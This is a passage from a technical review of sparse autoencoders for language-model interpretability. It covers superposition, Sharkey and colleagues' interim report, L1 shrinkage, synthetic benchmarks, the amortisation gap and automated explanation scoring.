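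Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2 small. At layer 4, accuracy rose from 0.60 with 8 times as many features as dimensions to 0.67 with 64 times as many, then fell to 0.66 with 128 times as many. They conclude that accuracy levels off, but the standard error with 1,112 pairs is about 0.014, and at layer 6 accuracy was still rising with the largest autoencoder.

These scores probably understate how well the whole code separates senses. In the worked example for "tie", the noun element has the largest weight, so PS-Eval would count the garment and the drawn match as one meaning even though the other elements distinguish them. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something other than meaning.

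One of the paper's examples illustrates the problem. The paper looks up which next tokens the top feature promotes. For outer space, these include "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and for the gap between teeth, they include "occupied" and "vacated". For "ball" meaning a dance, the list begins with "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". "Park", also on the list, probably completes "ballpark", though the paper takes it as a sign of a social gathering.

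PS-Eval is also limited by its labels. It takes its sentences from Word-in-Context, a dataset that labels whether two uses of a word have the same meaning but doesn't specify how fine the distinctions should be. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "club", which can refer to a social club in one sentence and a decision-making body in another. Human annotators counted these as the same meaning, while a language model did not. On a new dataset of the same kind, giving six language models a list of possible senses raised their average accuracy from 67.7% to 71.9%. Even an autoencoder with a perfect feature for every sense might therefore fail to match many of PS-Eval's labels.

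Results are more favourable in tests with broader categories. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how much a unit's activations differ between four parts of speech, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.34 for Gemma 2's original coordinates, 0.54 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.60 for one with about 65,000. However, a unit gets a perfect score if all its activations belong to one category, which favours features that are rarely active. When they took the 80 most active units for each part of speech, all four shared about 38% of the original coordinates and about 18% of the smaller autoencoder's features.

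### Reconstruction, sparsity and meaning

Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Two newer designs improve this trade-off between accuracy and sparsity: TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU, which sets activations below a threshold to zero. On PS-Eval, both did worse than a plain ReLU, with F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.67 compared with 0.76. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a better trade-off doesn't necessarily give features with clearer meanings.

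The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. An autoencoder with the same top feature for every use of a word would also get an F1 score of 0.67. One JumpReLU version did almost exactly this, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.50. By contrast, TopK with k = 384 had an F1 score of only 0.66, but its precision and recall imply an accuracy of 0.67, about the same as the 0.66 reported for ReLU at that size. But at layer 6, this TopK version was barely better than chance, while ReLU held up.

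The autoencoders also weren't equally sparse. ReLU had 531 active features on average, JumpReLU between 729 and 831, and TopK between 190 and 760. The original activation has only 768 numbers, so most of these codes are hardly sparse. The autoencoders that Fereidouni and colleagues tested had around 100 active features.

Minegishi and colleagues also note that specificity improves from about layer 6 onwards, although reconstruction gets worse and more features become active. But each layer has different activations, and senses may be easier to tell apart in later layers. Higher specificity is also ambiguous on its own, since random features have almost perfect specificity.

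Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give a theoretical reason for the conflict. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions of length one always occur together, and the autoencoder may use only one feature. A feature for one concept leaves a squared error of 1, while a feature that merges them leaves none, so training favours the merged feature. They prove more generally that, whenever the best autoencoder merges concepts, keeping them separate requires more active features or a larger error. The size of the increase depends on how often the concepts occur together, and their formulas for it assume perpendicular concepts that are either on or off.

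This doesn't fully explain the results on PS-Eval, because two senses of "tie" almost never apply to the same occurrence. The top feature may instead stay the same because it represents the word itself, which is present whichever sense is meant.

Some features merge senses. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to "cookies" both as food and as web technology, and another that responds to both sudden flashes and Adobe Flash. Adding a training penalty that discourages decomposable features produced separate features for these senses. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such mergers are.

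## Tests on artificial data with known features, 2022

Artificial data let researchers test whether a dictionary contains the true directions, which are unknown for words and activations. A researcher picks the directions, mixes them into data points, and checks whether the method finds them. Aharon and colleagues had tested K-SVD this way in 2006. Researchers returned to such tests in 2022, prompted by a theory from Anthropic that neural networks store more features than they have dimensions.

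### Toy models of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the theory on tiny networks. A feature in a real network might be a floppy ear in a picture or a mention of a particular person. In these experiments, it is simply one number in an artificial input x. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h and then tries to restore it:

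h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighting some features more than others.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on how often they are zero. If they are never zero, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignores the rest. If they are zero 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call storing more features than dimensions superposition. It never occurs without the ReLU.

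The ReLU matters even in the smallest case, where two features share one dimension with weights 1 and −1. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, then h = 0.8, and the network restores ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, both correct. If the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.5, then h = 0.3, and the network restores 0.3 and 0, both wrong. Such collisions become less common as the features become rarer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a ReLU can then restore both features almost perfectly, while any linear method leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

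Arora and colleagues had also used the word "superposition", but for a different claim, that the senses of a word lie in linear superposition in its vector. In their theory, the vector for "tie" is a weighted average of three sense vectors, because training averages over the word's contexts. Three vectors fit easily into 300 dimensions without overlapping, so this does not require superposition in its 2022 meaning, which concerns how many directions a space holds across all inputs. Several features can also be active in the same input, whereas a single use of "tie" normally has only one of its senses.

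Word vectors may well have both properties. Elhage and colleagues say that superposition can occur in word embeddings, and 2,000 discourse atoms in 300 dimensions would be an example if the atoms are real features. But finding 2,000 atoms doesn't prove superposition, since one can fit a dictionary of any size to any data.

Elhage and colleagues suggested building networks without superposition, using sparse coding to find the features afterwards, or combining the two. They expected sparse coding to be a major engineering challenge for large models, partly because nobody knows how many features to look for.

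### The interim report

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried sparse coding three months later. Their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (December 2022), begins with artificial data. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each data point is a sum of about five of these directions on average, with each direction multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1.

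To make the data more realistic, they made some features much more common than others, with probabilities that fall exponentially along the list. They also wanted correlated features, so the program draws correlated random numbers and turns them into probabilities. Each feature then switches on independently, which keeps the correlations weak. Even if two features' probabilities always rose and fell together, the features would coincide only about a third more often than by chance. (This assumes new probabilities for every data point, spread evenly over their range.)

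The autoencoder computes a code c and a reconstruction x̂:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dc

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on c. The columns of the dictionary D have length one, so training can't lower the penalty by shrinking c and scaling up D, as it can with SPINE's loss. The design is otherwise simpler than SPINE's, with no cap on activations and one sparsity term instead of two.

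To measure recovery, Sharkey and colleagues used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

MMCS = average over true directions f of (largest cosine between f and any column of D)

If the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned ones are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the best matches have cosine similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.9. The order of the elements doesn't matter. For 512 random elements in 256 dimensions, the score would be about 0.19, so recovery is easy to distinguish from chance.

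Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A dictionary that merged every pair of perpendicular features into one element would still score 0.71, even though it would contain no true features. Duplicates and useless extra elements also don't lower the score, as Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge.

With 512 elements in the dictionary, the autoencoder recovered the true directions for penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3. A weaker penalty gave good reconstructions but the wrong directions. Dictionaries up to eight times too large still recovered nearly all the true directions, and the MMCS fell only slowly as the size increased. This is useful because the number of features in real data is unknown.

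The result surprised Sharkey and colleagues, who had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using directions unrelated to the true ones. They also tried a denoising autoencoder, which, like SPINE, receives noisy inputs. It also recovered the features, but usually slightly less well, and the noise level needed more careful tuning than the penalty did.

Still, this was an easy problem. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06. When one estimates an inactive feature's activation by taking the inner product with its direction, the five active features together add an error of about 0.08, compared with an average activation of 0.5. A learned threshold can remove most of this error. In the comments on the report, Charlie Steiner objected that twice as many features as dimensions seemed too few, and Sharkey agreed that real networks probably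 have much stronger interference.

### Choosing the settings without knowing the answer

Researchers can compute MMCS only when they know the true feature directions, so they can't use it to choose the penalty and dictionary size for a language model. Sharkey and colleagues therefore looked for signs of good settings that they could also measure on real data.

The number of dead units, which are never active, is one sign of whether the dictionary size and penalty are suitable. On the artificial data, dead units almost never appeared when the dictionary had no more elements than there were true features. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. The largest dictionary and strongest penalty without dead units fell within the range where recovery of the true features was best.

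A flat stretch in the loss also indicated a good penalty. As the penalty rises, the reconstruction error stays roughly constant for a while and then jumps, and the total activation levels off before falling to zero. Recovery of the known features was good where both were flat. But this method was little help in choosing the dictionary size, and the researchers later dropped it.

Finally, they compared dictionaries with one another. Dictionaries that have learned the true features should agree, whereas incorrect ones can differ in many ways. They therefore calculated the MMCS between each dictionary and all the larger ones, and expected it to peak at the correct size. However, a dictionary that is too small may agree with the larger ones just as well, because it may learn only the most common features, which they also contain. In the published plot, agreement seems to be highest at half the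 correct size. High agreement is therefore better evidence that a dictionary's elements are real features than that it contains all of them.

### Weak results on language models

Sharkey and colleagues then trained autoencoders on activations from a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia. The signs of how many features the model had were inconsistent. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead units, which suggested more than 100,000 features, but the loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 elements and was flat around 32,000, with no clear peak. Dictionaries of different sizes had much less in common than on the artificial data. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell which settings were right, or whether they had found the model's features.

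Sharkey later listed several regrets in a comment, including the figure of 100,000 features for a model with 256 dimensions, or about 400 per dimension. The report had called the evidence very weak, but many people read too much into the number. Sharkey also strongly suspected that the autoencoders on the language model were undertrained. An undertrained autoencoder may have no dead units only because training has not yet switched any off.

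The third regret was a scaling error. The program divided the L1 penalty by the number of dictionary elements, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each activation. The report had found that larger dictionaries need larger penalties, mostly because of this division. When other researchers replicated the work in June 2023 without the division, the same penalty worked for a wide range of sizes. The division may also partly explain the slow fall in MMCS for oversized dictionaries. At eight times the correct size, a nominal penalty of 0.1 acts like 0.0125 at the original size, which is below the range that had worked.

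In early 2023 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated their experiments on a smaller scale in *Minor sparse coding update*. They used artificial data with eight features per dimension and a language model whose layers pass on only 16 numbers per token. They trained the autoencoders on a wider part of one layer, with 64 numbers. This time, the plots for artificial and real data looked much more alike. The researchers estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per dimension, of which roughly 600 were easy to label.

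The slides list 31 randomly sampled features, which are more informative than a few chosen examples. One feature responds to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to Greek letters, and another to the 9 in dates like 19xx. The researchers marked six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly so. Some others look mixed, such as one for the word "parking" and the token "Im". As with word factors, the feature labels describe the strongest examples.

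In the replications on a similarly small transformer, the best matches between dictionaries, which the MMCS averages, fell into two groups. Some elements were nearly identical to one in a larger dictionary, while others had best matches of about 0.25 to 0.4, no better than random directions. An average of 0.6 could therefore mean that half the elements had good matches and half had none. Most elements in a dictionary of 2,048 had no counterpart in a dictionary of 4,096, but the number with a close match was higher than for a dictionary of 512, an improvement that the low average had hidden.

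Tristan Hume, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, commented on the interim report that Anthropic had also been training autoencoders for sparse coding, with simpler artificial data in which all features were equally common and uncorrelated. Anthropic had found clear bends in the loss on artificial data, but none on real data. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, whom Sharkey supervised, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published larger studies of language models with this kind of autoencoder. Sharkey estimated that the interim report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months.

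### Why an L1 penalty shrinks activations

An L1 penalty makes activations too small even when every direction is correct. A commenter on the interim report gave a minimal example, in which the true activation is 2 and the autoencoder has to minimise

(2 − x)² + x

The correct answer, x = 2, has a loss of 2, but the loss is lowest at x = 1.5, where it is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. The same effect turned 5d₃ into 4.5d₃ in the example worked by hand.

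For a single element of length one and a penalty λ, a true activation g becomes g − λ/2, or zero if g is smaller than λ/2. Some programs average the squared error over the d coordinates of the vector, which makes the penalty d times as strong relative to the error. With a penalty c, the result is then g − cd/2, which *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) credits to Wright and Sharkey. Every activation loses the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger share and the weakest become zero.

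The MMCS can't detect this problem because it compares only directions. An autoencoder could have a perfect score and still get every activation wrong.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps the dictionary and the choice of active elements fixed, then adjusts the activations to give the best reconstruction. The activations tended to rise in autoencoders with an L1 penalty but showed no consistent change in TopK autoencoders, which have no such penalty. When *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test, the L1 activations rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the gap in reconstruction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes detecting which features are active separately from estimating their size, because the penalty is useful for detection but harmful for estimation.

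The L1 penalty also helps select among exact representations of the same vector. For example, an autoencoder can represent (1, 0) exactly with the element (1, 0) and an activation of 1, or with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 0.83. If two active elements are allowed, TopK alone does not favor the first representation. An L1 penalty does favor it, because its activations add up to 1 instead of 1.67. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that adding this penalty to TopK made the features from different training runs more similar.

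### Harder artificial data

Recent tests use far more features per dimension than the interim report did. The last column gives the number of elements in the main tests.

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Active on average | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, 2022 | 512 | 256 | 2 | 5 | 512 |
| *Sanity Checks*, 2026 | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 20 | 3,200 |
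| *SynthSAEBench*, 2026 | 16,384 | 768 | 21 | 34 | 4,096 |

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy. In their data, interference on an inactive feature is about half the size of a typical activation, compared with about a sixth in the interim report. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned element was above 0.8.

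When all features were equally common, one modern design, BatchTopK, explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9%, perhaps because its strict limit on active elements allows fewer other solutions. When some features were much more common than others, the explained variance was about 71%, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and three other designs recovered between 7% and 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

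A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the true directions. Even if Yun and colleagues had reported one for their transformer factors, it would not have shown that the factors were BERT's own features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes the data more realistic by adding stronger structure. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, "golden retriever" would require "dog", and "dog" would require "animal". Features with the same parent exclude one another, so "dog" and "bird" could not both be active. Feature frequencies fall off roughly as word frequencies do, and features are also correlated in other ways.

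The tests treated each dictionary element as a detector for the true feature it matched best. The best design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 despite relatively poor reconstructions. It trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the data on their own. Logistic regression, trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974, so the data contained most of the information the autoencoder missed.

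Matching pursuit, which resembles the greedy coding step that Arora and colleagues used for discourse atoms, gave the best reconstructions but poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its features got worse. It seems to use accidental overlaps between directions, as the greedy procedure did when it chose d₃ for an equal mix of d₁ and d₂. Surprisingly, plain L1 autoencoders matched the true directions best when activation strengths varied a lot.

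Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the autoencoders themselves are the bottleneck, since every feature in the data is a direction by construction. This is fair for the artificial data, but real networks may also have features that aren't directions. Their dictionary also has only a quarter as many elements as the data has features, which makes it more likely to mix features. They chose this size because they expect dictionaries for large language models always to be too small. The results of Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large enough dictionary wouldn't solve the problem on its own.

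Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so it's unclear which artificial data set most resembles real activations. Networks trained on board games are a compromise, because their activations are real and the state of the board is known. In a chess test described by Shi and colleagues, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well single elements detect properties of the board. Supervised classifiers scored 0.98, and dictionaries trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11. The dictionaries had found some of what the network learned, but much less than its activations contained.

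## How the earlier methods differ from modern sparse autoencoders

Two papers from autumn 2023 made sparse autoencoders a standard tool for studying language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) decomposed the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output, mainly in two small Pythia models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer.

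Many of these neurons are hard to interpret. One, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 in detail. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for strong ones, and no single neuron picks out Arabic script in the same way.

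### Old and new side by side

| Study | Vectors | Number of vectors | Dictionary elements | How it finds a code | Main evidence of meaning | Changes the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Word vectors | About 60,000 | 2,000 | Greedy search, at most 5 weights | Matching atoms to word senses | No |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Word vectors | 15,000 | 1,000 | One pass, two sparsity losses | Word intrusion | No |
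| Yun and colleagues | BERT activations | 40 million | Not stated | Iterative search, L1 penalty | Top examples, edited sentences | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia activations | 5 to 50 million | Half to 8 times the dimensions | One pass, L1 penalty | Automated explanations | Yes |
| Bricken and colleagues | Activations of 512 neurons | 8 billion | 512 to 131,072 | One pass, L1 penalty | Human and automated scores | Yes |

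SPINE already used an autoencoder to compute codes in one pass in 2017. The larger changes were in the amount of data and in what the last column lists.

A vocabulary has a fixed number of words, so a dictionary trained on word embeddings soon runs out of data. Contextual activations are practically unlimited, since every new sentence produces more. Bricken and colleagues found that more training data made their features look sharper, and they avoided training on any activation twice.

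Running a separate search for each vector is slow with this much data. At the speed of Yun and colleagues' training, 8 billion activations would take more than a year on one graphics card. Cunningham and colleagues trained an autoencoder on up to 50 million activations in under an hour, also on one card.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained much larger dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is about as many active features as in the GloVe codes of Faruqui and colleagues, but from a dictionary some ten thousand times as large.

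Many features in large dictionaries go unused, however. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest of the three dictionaries and 65% in the largest, which leaves roughly 12 million working features out of 34 million. Bricken and colleagues had tried to limit this by periodically resetting dead units to respond to activations that the dictionary reconstructed badly.

Templeton and colleagues also fixed a flaw in SPINE's loss, where shrinking an activation and lengthening its dictionary element lowers the penalty. Their L1 penalty prevents this by multiplying each activation by the length of its dictionary element.

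### The amortisation gap

An autoencoder optimises its encoder once, during training, instead of running a separate optimisation for every vector. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and the amortisation gap is the accuracy lost compared with the best possible code.

The example in the section on rotation, with three directions 120 degrees apart, shows where the gap comes from. Suppose one or two of the three meanings can now be present at once, each with a weight of 1. A simple encoder takes the inner product of the input with each direction and replaces negative results with zero.

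| Input | Inner products | Encoder's code | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| d₁ + d₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The encoder gets the first input right but halves both weights for the second. Doubling all the encoder's own weights would fix the second input but give d₁ a weight of 2 for the first. A search over non-negative codes finds the correct weights for both inputs, apart from some shrinkage if it uses an L1 penalty.

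O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that no encoder of this kind can recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions. In outline, the proof supposes that a perfect encoder exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Feed the encoder one feature at a time. Before the ReLU, the unit for that feature must show its exact weight, and every other unit must show zero or less.
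2. Now feed it two features together. Everything before the ReLU is linear, so the results for the two features add up. The first unit must still show the first feature's exact weight, so the second feature must contribute exactly zero to it.
3. The same applies to every pair. The table of what each feature contributes to each unit therefore has nonzero numbers on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.
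4. With N features, such a table has rank N, meaning that its rows are linearly independent. But the inputs have only M dimensions, and a linear map from M dimensions can't produce a table of rank greater than M. If M is smaller than N, this is impossible.

This worst-case result shows that the encoder gets some codes wrong, but not how many or how badly. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that a similar encoder can get most codes right if the data are random and the encoder starts close to the right dictionary. The theorem also covers only the codes, not the dictionary, so an autoencoder could learn all the right directions and still misjudge which of them an input contains.

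O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, where three features were active at a time. They compared an ordinary sparse autoencoder with one whose encoder has an extra hidden layer, and with sparse coding that searches for each code. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and estimated weights, after pairing each true feature with a different learned one.

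When training used the true codes, the encoder with an extra layer scored about 0.1 higher than the ordinary encoder. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding's codes scored over 10% higher than those of the other methods, and its dictionary was about 10% better than the autoencoder's. Searching for better codes while keeping the autoencoder's dictionary made little difference in this case, so the dictionary was part of the problem.

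Some of sparse coding's lead may be an artefact. The paper describes the weights as normally distributed, so half of them are negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU can't output negative numbers. Even if it got every positive weight right and gave zero for every negative one, its correlation with the true weights would be only about 0.73. The formula for sparse coding has no such restriction. The training set also had only about 1,000 points, very few for training an encoder. The comparison between the two encoders is fairer because both end in a ReLU. The gap between them grew slightly in a test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

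O'Neill and colleagues then trained all three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2, with 16,896 features each. To score 500 features per method, they had one copy of GPT-4o explain each feature and a second copy use the explanation to predict which texts activate the feature.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Active features | Dead features | Median F1 of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
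| Sparse autoencoder | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| Extra hidden layer in the encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 19, ignoring tiny weights | None | About 0.6 |

Iterative sparse coding lost its advantage here. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not trained it well enough. Its codes were also sparser, so the errors are hard to compare. The version with the extra hidden layer did better on every measure except dead features, but O'Neill and colleagues have no explanation for why interpretability improved so much.

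### Why choose a weak encoder?

Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classical algorithms before choosing an autoencoder, which they call a weak method. They chose it partly because it scales better and partly because they worried that iterative search might be too strong. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, so a language model presumably doesn't do it. A powerful search could therefore recover features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model can't access. An encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU resembles a layer of the model, so it should be about as good at picking out features as the model is.

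O'Neill and colleagues find it too restrictive to limit the encoder to a single ReLU, because the activations of a deep transformer result from many rounds of computation. This argument seems to miss part of the worry, which is about what later layers can read rather than how the activations arose. Still, several later layers together can read more than one layer can, so the limit is probably too strict. High explanation scores don't settle the question either, because they mostly reflect which texts activate a feature, and a strong encoder might score well with features the model never uses.

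However, the encoder does need some freedom to use different directions from the decoder. Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions for both, which halves the memory and works well on the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues learned separate directions for each. In a comment published with their paper, Neel Nanda reports that he replicated the main results on another one-layer model and found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions. Nanda attributes this to the decoder having to match the feature, while the encoder has to detect it without reacting to similar features. The unit for d₂ in the section on SPINE works this way.

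Some recent work has returned to older algorithms. One compromise, which O'Neill and colleagues credit to Nanda and colleagues (2024), trains an ordinary autoencoder and then replaces the encoder with a search such as matching pursuit. O'Neill and colleagues also tried least angle regression, a 2004 method for solving the L1 problem. On their small artificial data sets, it clearly beat their own gradient-based versions of both sparse coding and the autoencoder, so how well the optimisation is done may matter as much as which of the two approaches is used. Templeton and colleagues cite work by Tamkin and colleagues that finds interpretable features in transformers using binary (on-off) codes, similar to those Faruqui and colleagues had used for word vectors.

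The *SynthSAEBench* tests give another reason to prefer weak encoders. Matching pursuit, a stronger search method, learned poor features in these tests because it exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

### Scores from automated explanations

A person can read the top words for 1,000 dimensions but can't read text examples for millions of features. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 is given five passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short explanation of it. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation on every token of ten other passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

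The paper lists the first five features of one dictionary, whose features are in arbitrary order. The explanation "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than chance. These examples are more informative than the hand-picked ones in much of the earlier work, and they show that many explanations match their features only loosely.

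On average, the autoencoder's features scored much higher than random directions, PCA and ICA in the early layers. By layer 4 ICA scored about as well, and in the last layer the autoencoder was barely better than the alternatives. Features from dictionaries with fewer elements than dimensions were about as interpretable as those from overcomplete dictionaries. An overcomplete dictionary therefore seems to help by covering more of the activations rather than by making each feature clearer.

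Bricken and colleagues also had one of their team score features and neurons, without knowing which was which, on a scale up to 14. The scoring covered the whole range of activations so that it didn't rely on the strongest examples. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. They also tested whether Claude could use an explanation to predict which next tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

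In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the control experiment missing from the work on transformer factors. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, features from the random copies often had explanation scores similar to those from the trained models. Reconstruction scores were often similar too.

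The only version that scored near chance gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector, so a stable vector for each token seems to be enough for a good score. Language already consists of sparse, recognisable pieces, and a random network may preserve much of that structure.

Features in the random models usually responded to one token or a handful of tokens, whatever the layer, whereas those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represent more abstract concepts. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found that many of the resulting features responded to a single token. They could not interpret the others.

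The trained and random models were also easier to tell apart when they were small, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a high average score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned.

### Testing features by changing the model

The training of an autoencoder never uses the model's output. If changing a feature affects the output in the way its label suggests, that is independent evidence for the label. For a feature with activation f and direction d, Bricken and colleagues replaced the activation vector x with

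x − f · d

and let the rest of the model run. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting a full stop, which also occurs in other scripts. They also did the reverse. After the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", they fixed a feature at its highest observed value and checked that the model's continuation matched the label.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how precisely they could locate a behaviour using features. In their task, a model reads that Alice and Bob went to the store and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and it should name Bob as the recipient. In a second version, another name such as "Vanessa" replaces "Bob". They copied feature activations from the second version into the first, a few at a time, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the second version. They needed to copy fewer sparse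 features than principal components to get equally close. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity itself mattered. Faruqui and colleagues had no such control for their word vectors.

These tests had no direct equivalent for static word vectors, because the vectors are the end product of training and not a step inside a larger network. Researchers could change the vectors and observe how a separate classifier responds, but that would show only what the classifier uses.

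Interventions can also measure how much a dictionary leaves out. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstruction from their 4,096 features, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to its predictions. With 131,072 features it kept 94.5%. They advise caution about these figures because the remaining few percent may require a very large number of rare features. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in a small Pythia model with a reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. That is a large loss, roughly like choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 25.

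A direction's effect on the output shows that it matters in the model's computation, but other directions could have the same effect. Supervised methods still do better at finding a variable that someone can already name, as they did on the *MIB* benchmark and in the chess test.

### Is there one right dictionary?

Arora and colleagues took the agreement between repeated runs as a sign that their atoms were real. Bricken and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing autoencoders for two transformers that had the same training data but different random starting weights. Both autoencoders had a feature for Arabic script, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Many features thus seem to reflect something both networks learned from the text.

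The number of features is less clear. As the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three. One responds mostly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 features there were many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suspect that similar features form tight clusters and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one element. If so, the exact number matters less.

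Peng and colleagues' *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* describes a different pattern, in which larger dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones. About 30% of the features in their smallest dictionary did not persist in the larger ones, so some may have split. Their uniqueness theorem compares dictionaries that reproduce the data exactly, but real autoencoders leave some error, and a dictionary can have fewer elements if more error is allowed. Cunningham and colleagues found no point at which allowing more active features suddenly stopped helping, and they take this as some evidence that there isn't a single correct decomposition.

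Splitting may also come from the L1 penalty. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Suppose the activation for "the" in a physics text is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for the word and one for the topic. Representing it with both directions gives a penalty of 2. A single element pointing halfway between them gives a penalty of 1.41, so having a separate feature for every combination of word and topic lowers the penalty.

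Bricken and colleagues consider this explanation but think many of the combined features are real. In a physics text, "the" makes particular nouns likely, and a general effect of "the" added to a general effect of physics can't predict those nouns as sharply. Ethayarajh's finding that "the" has some of the most variable activations in older models fits either explanation.

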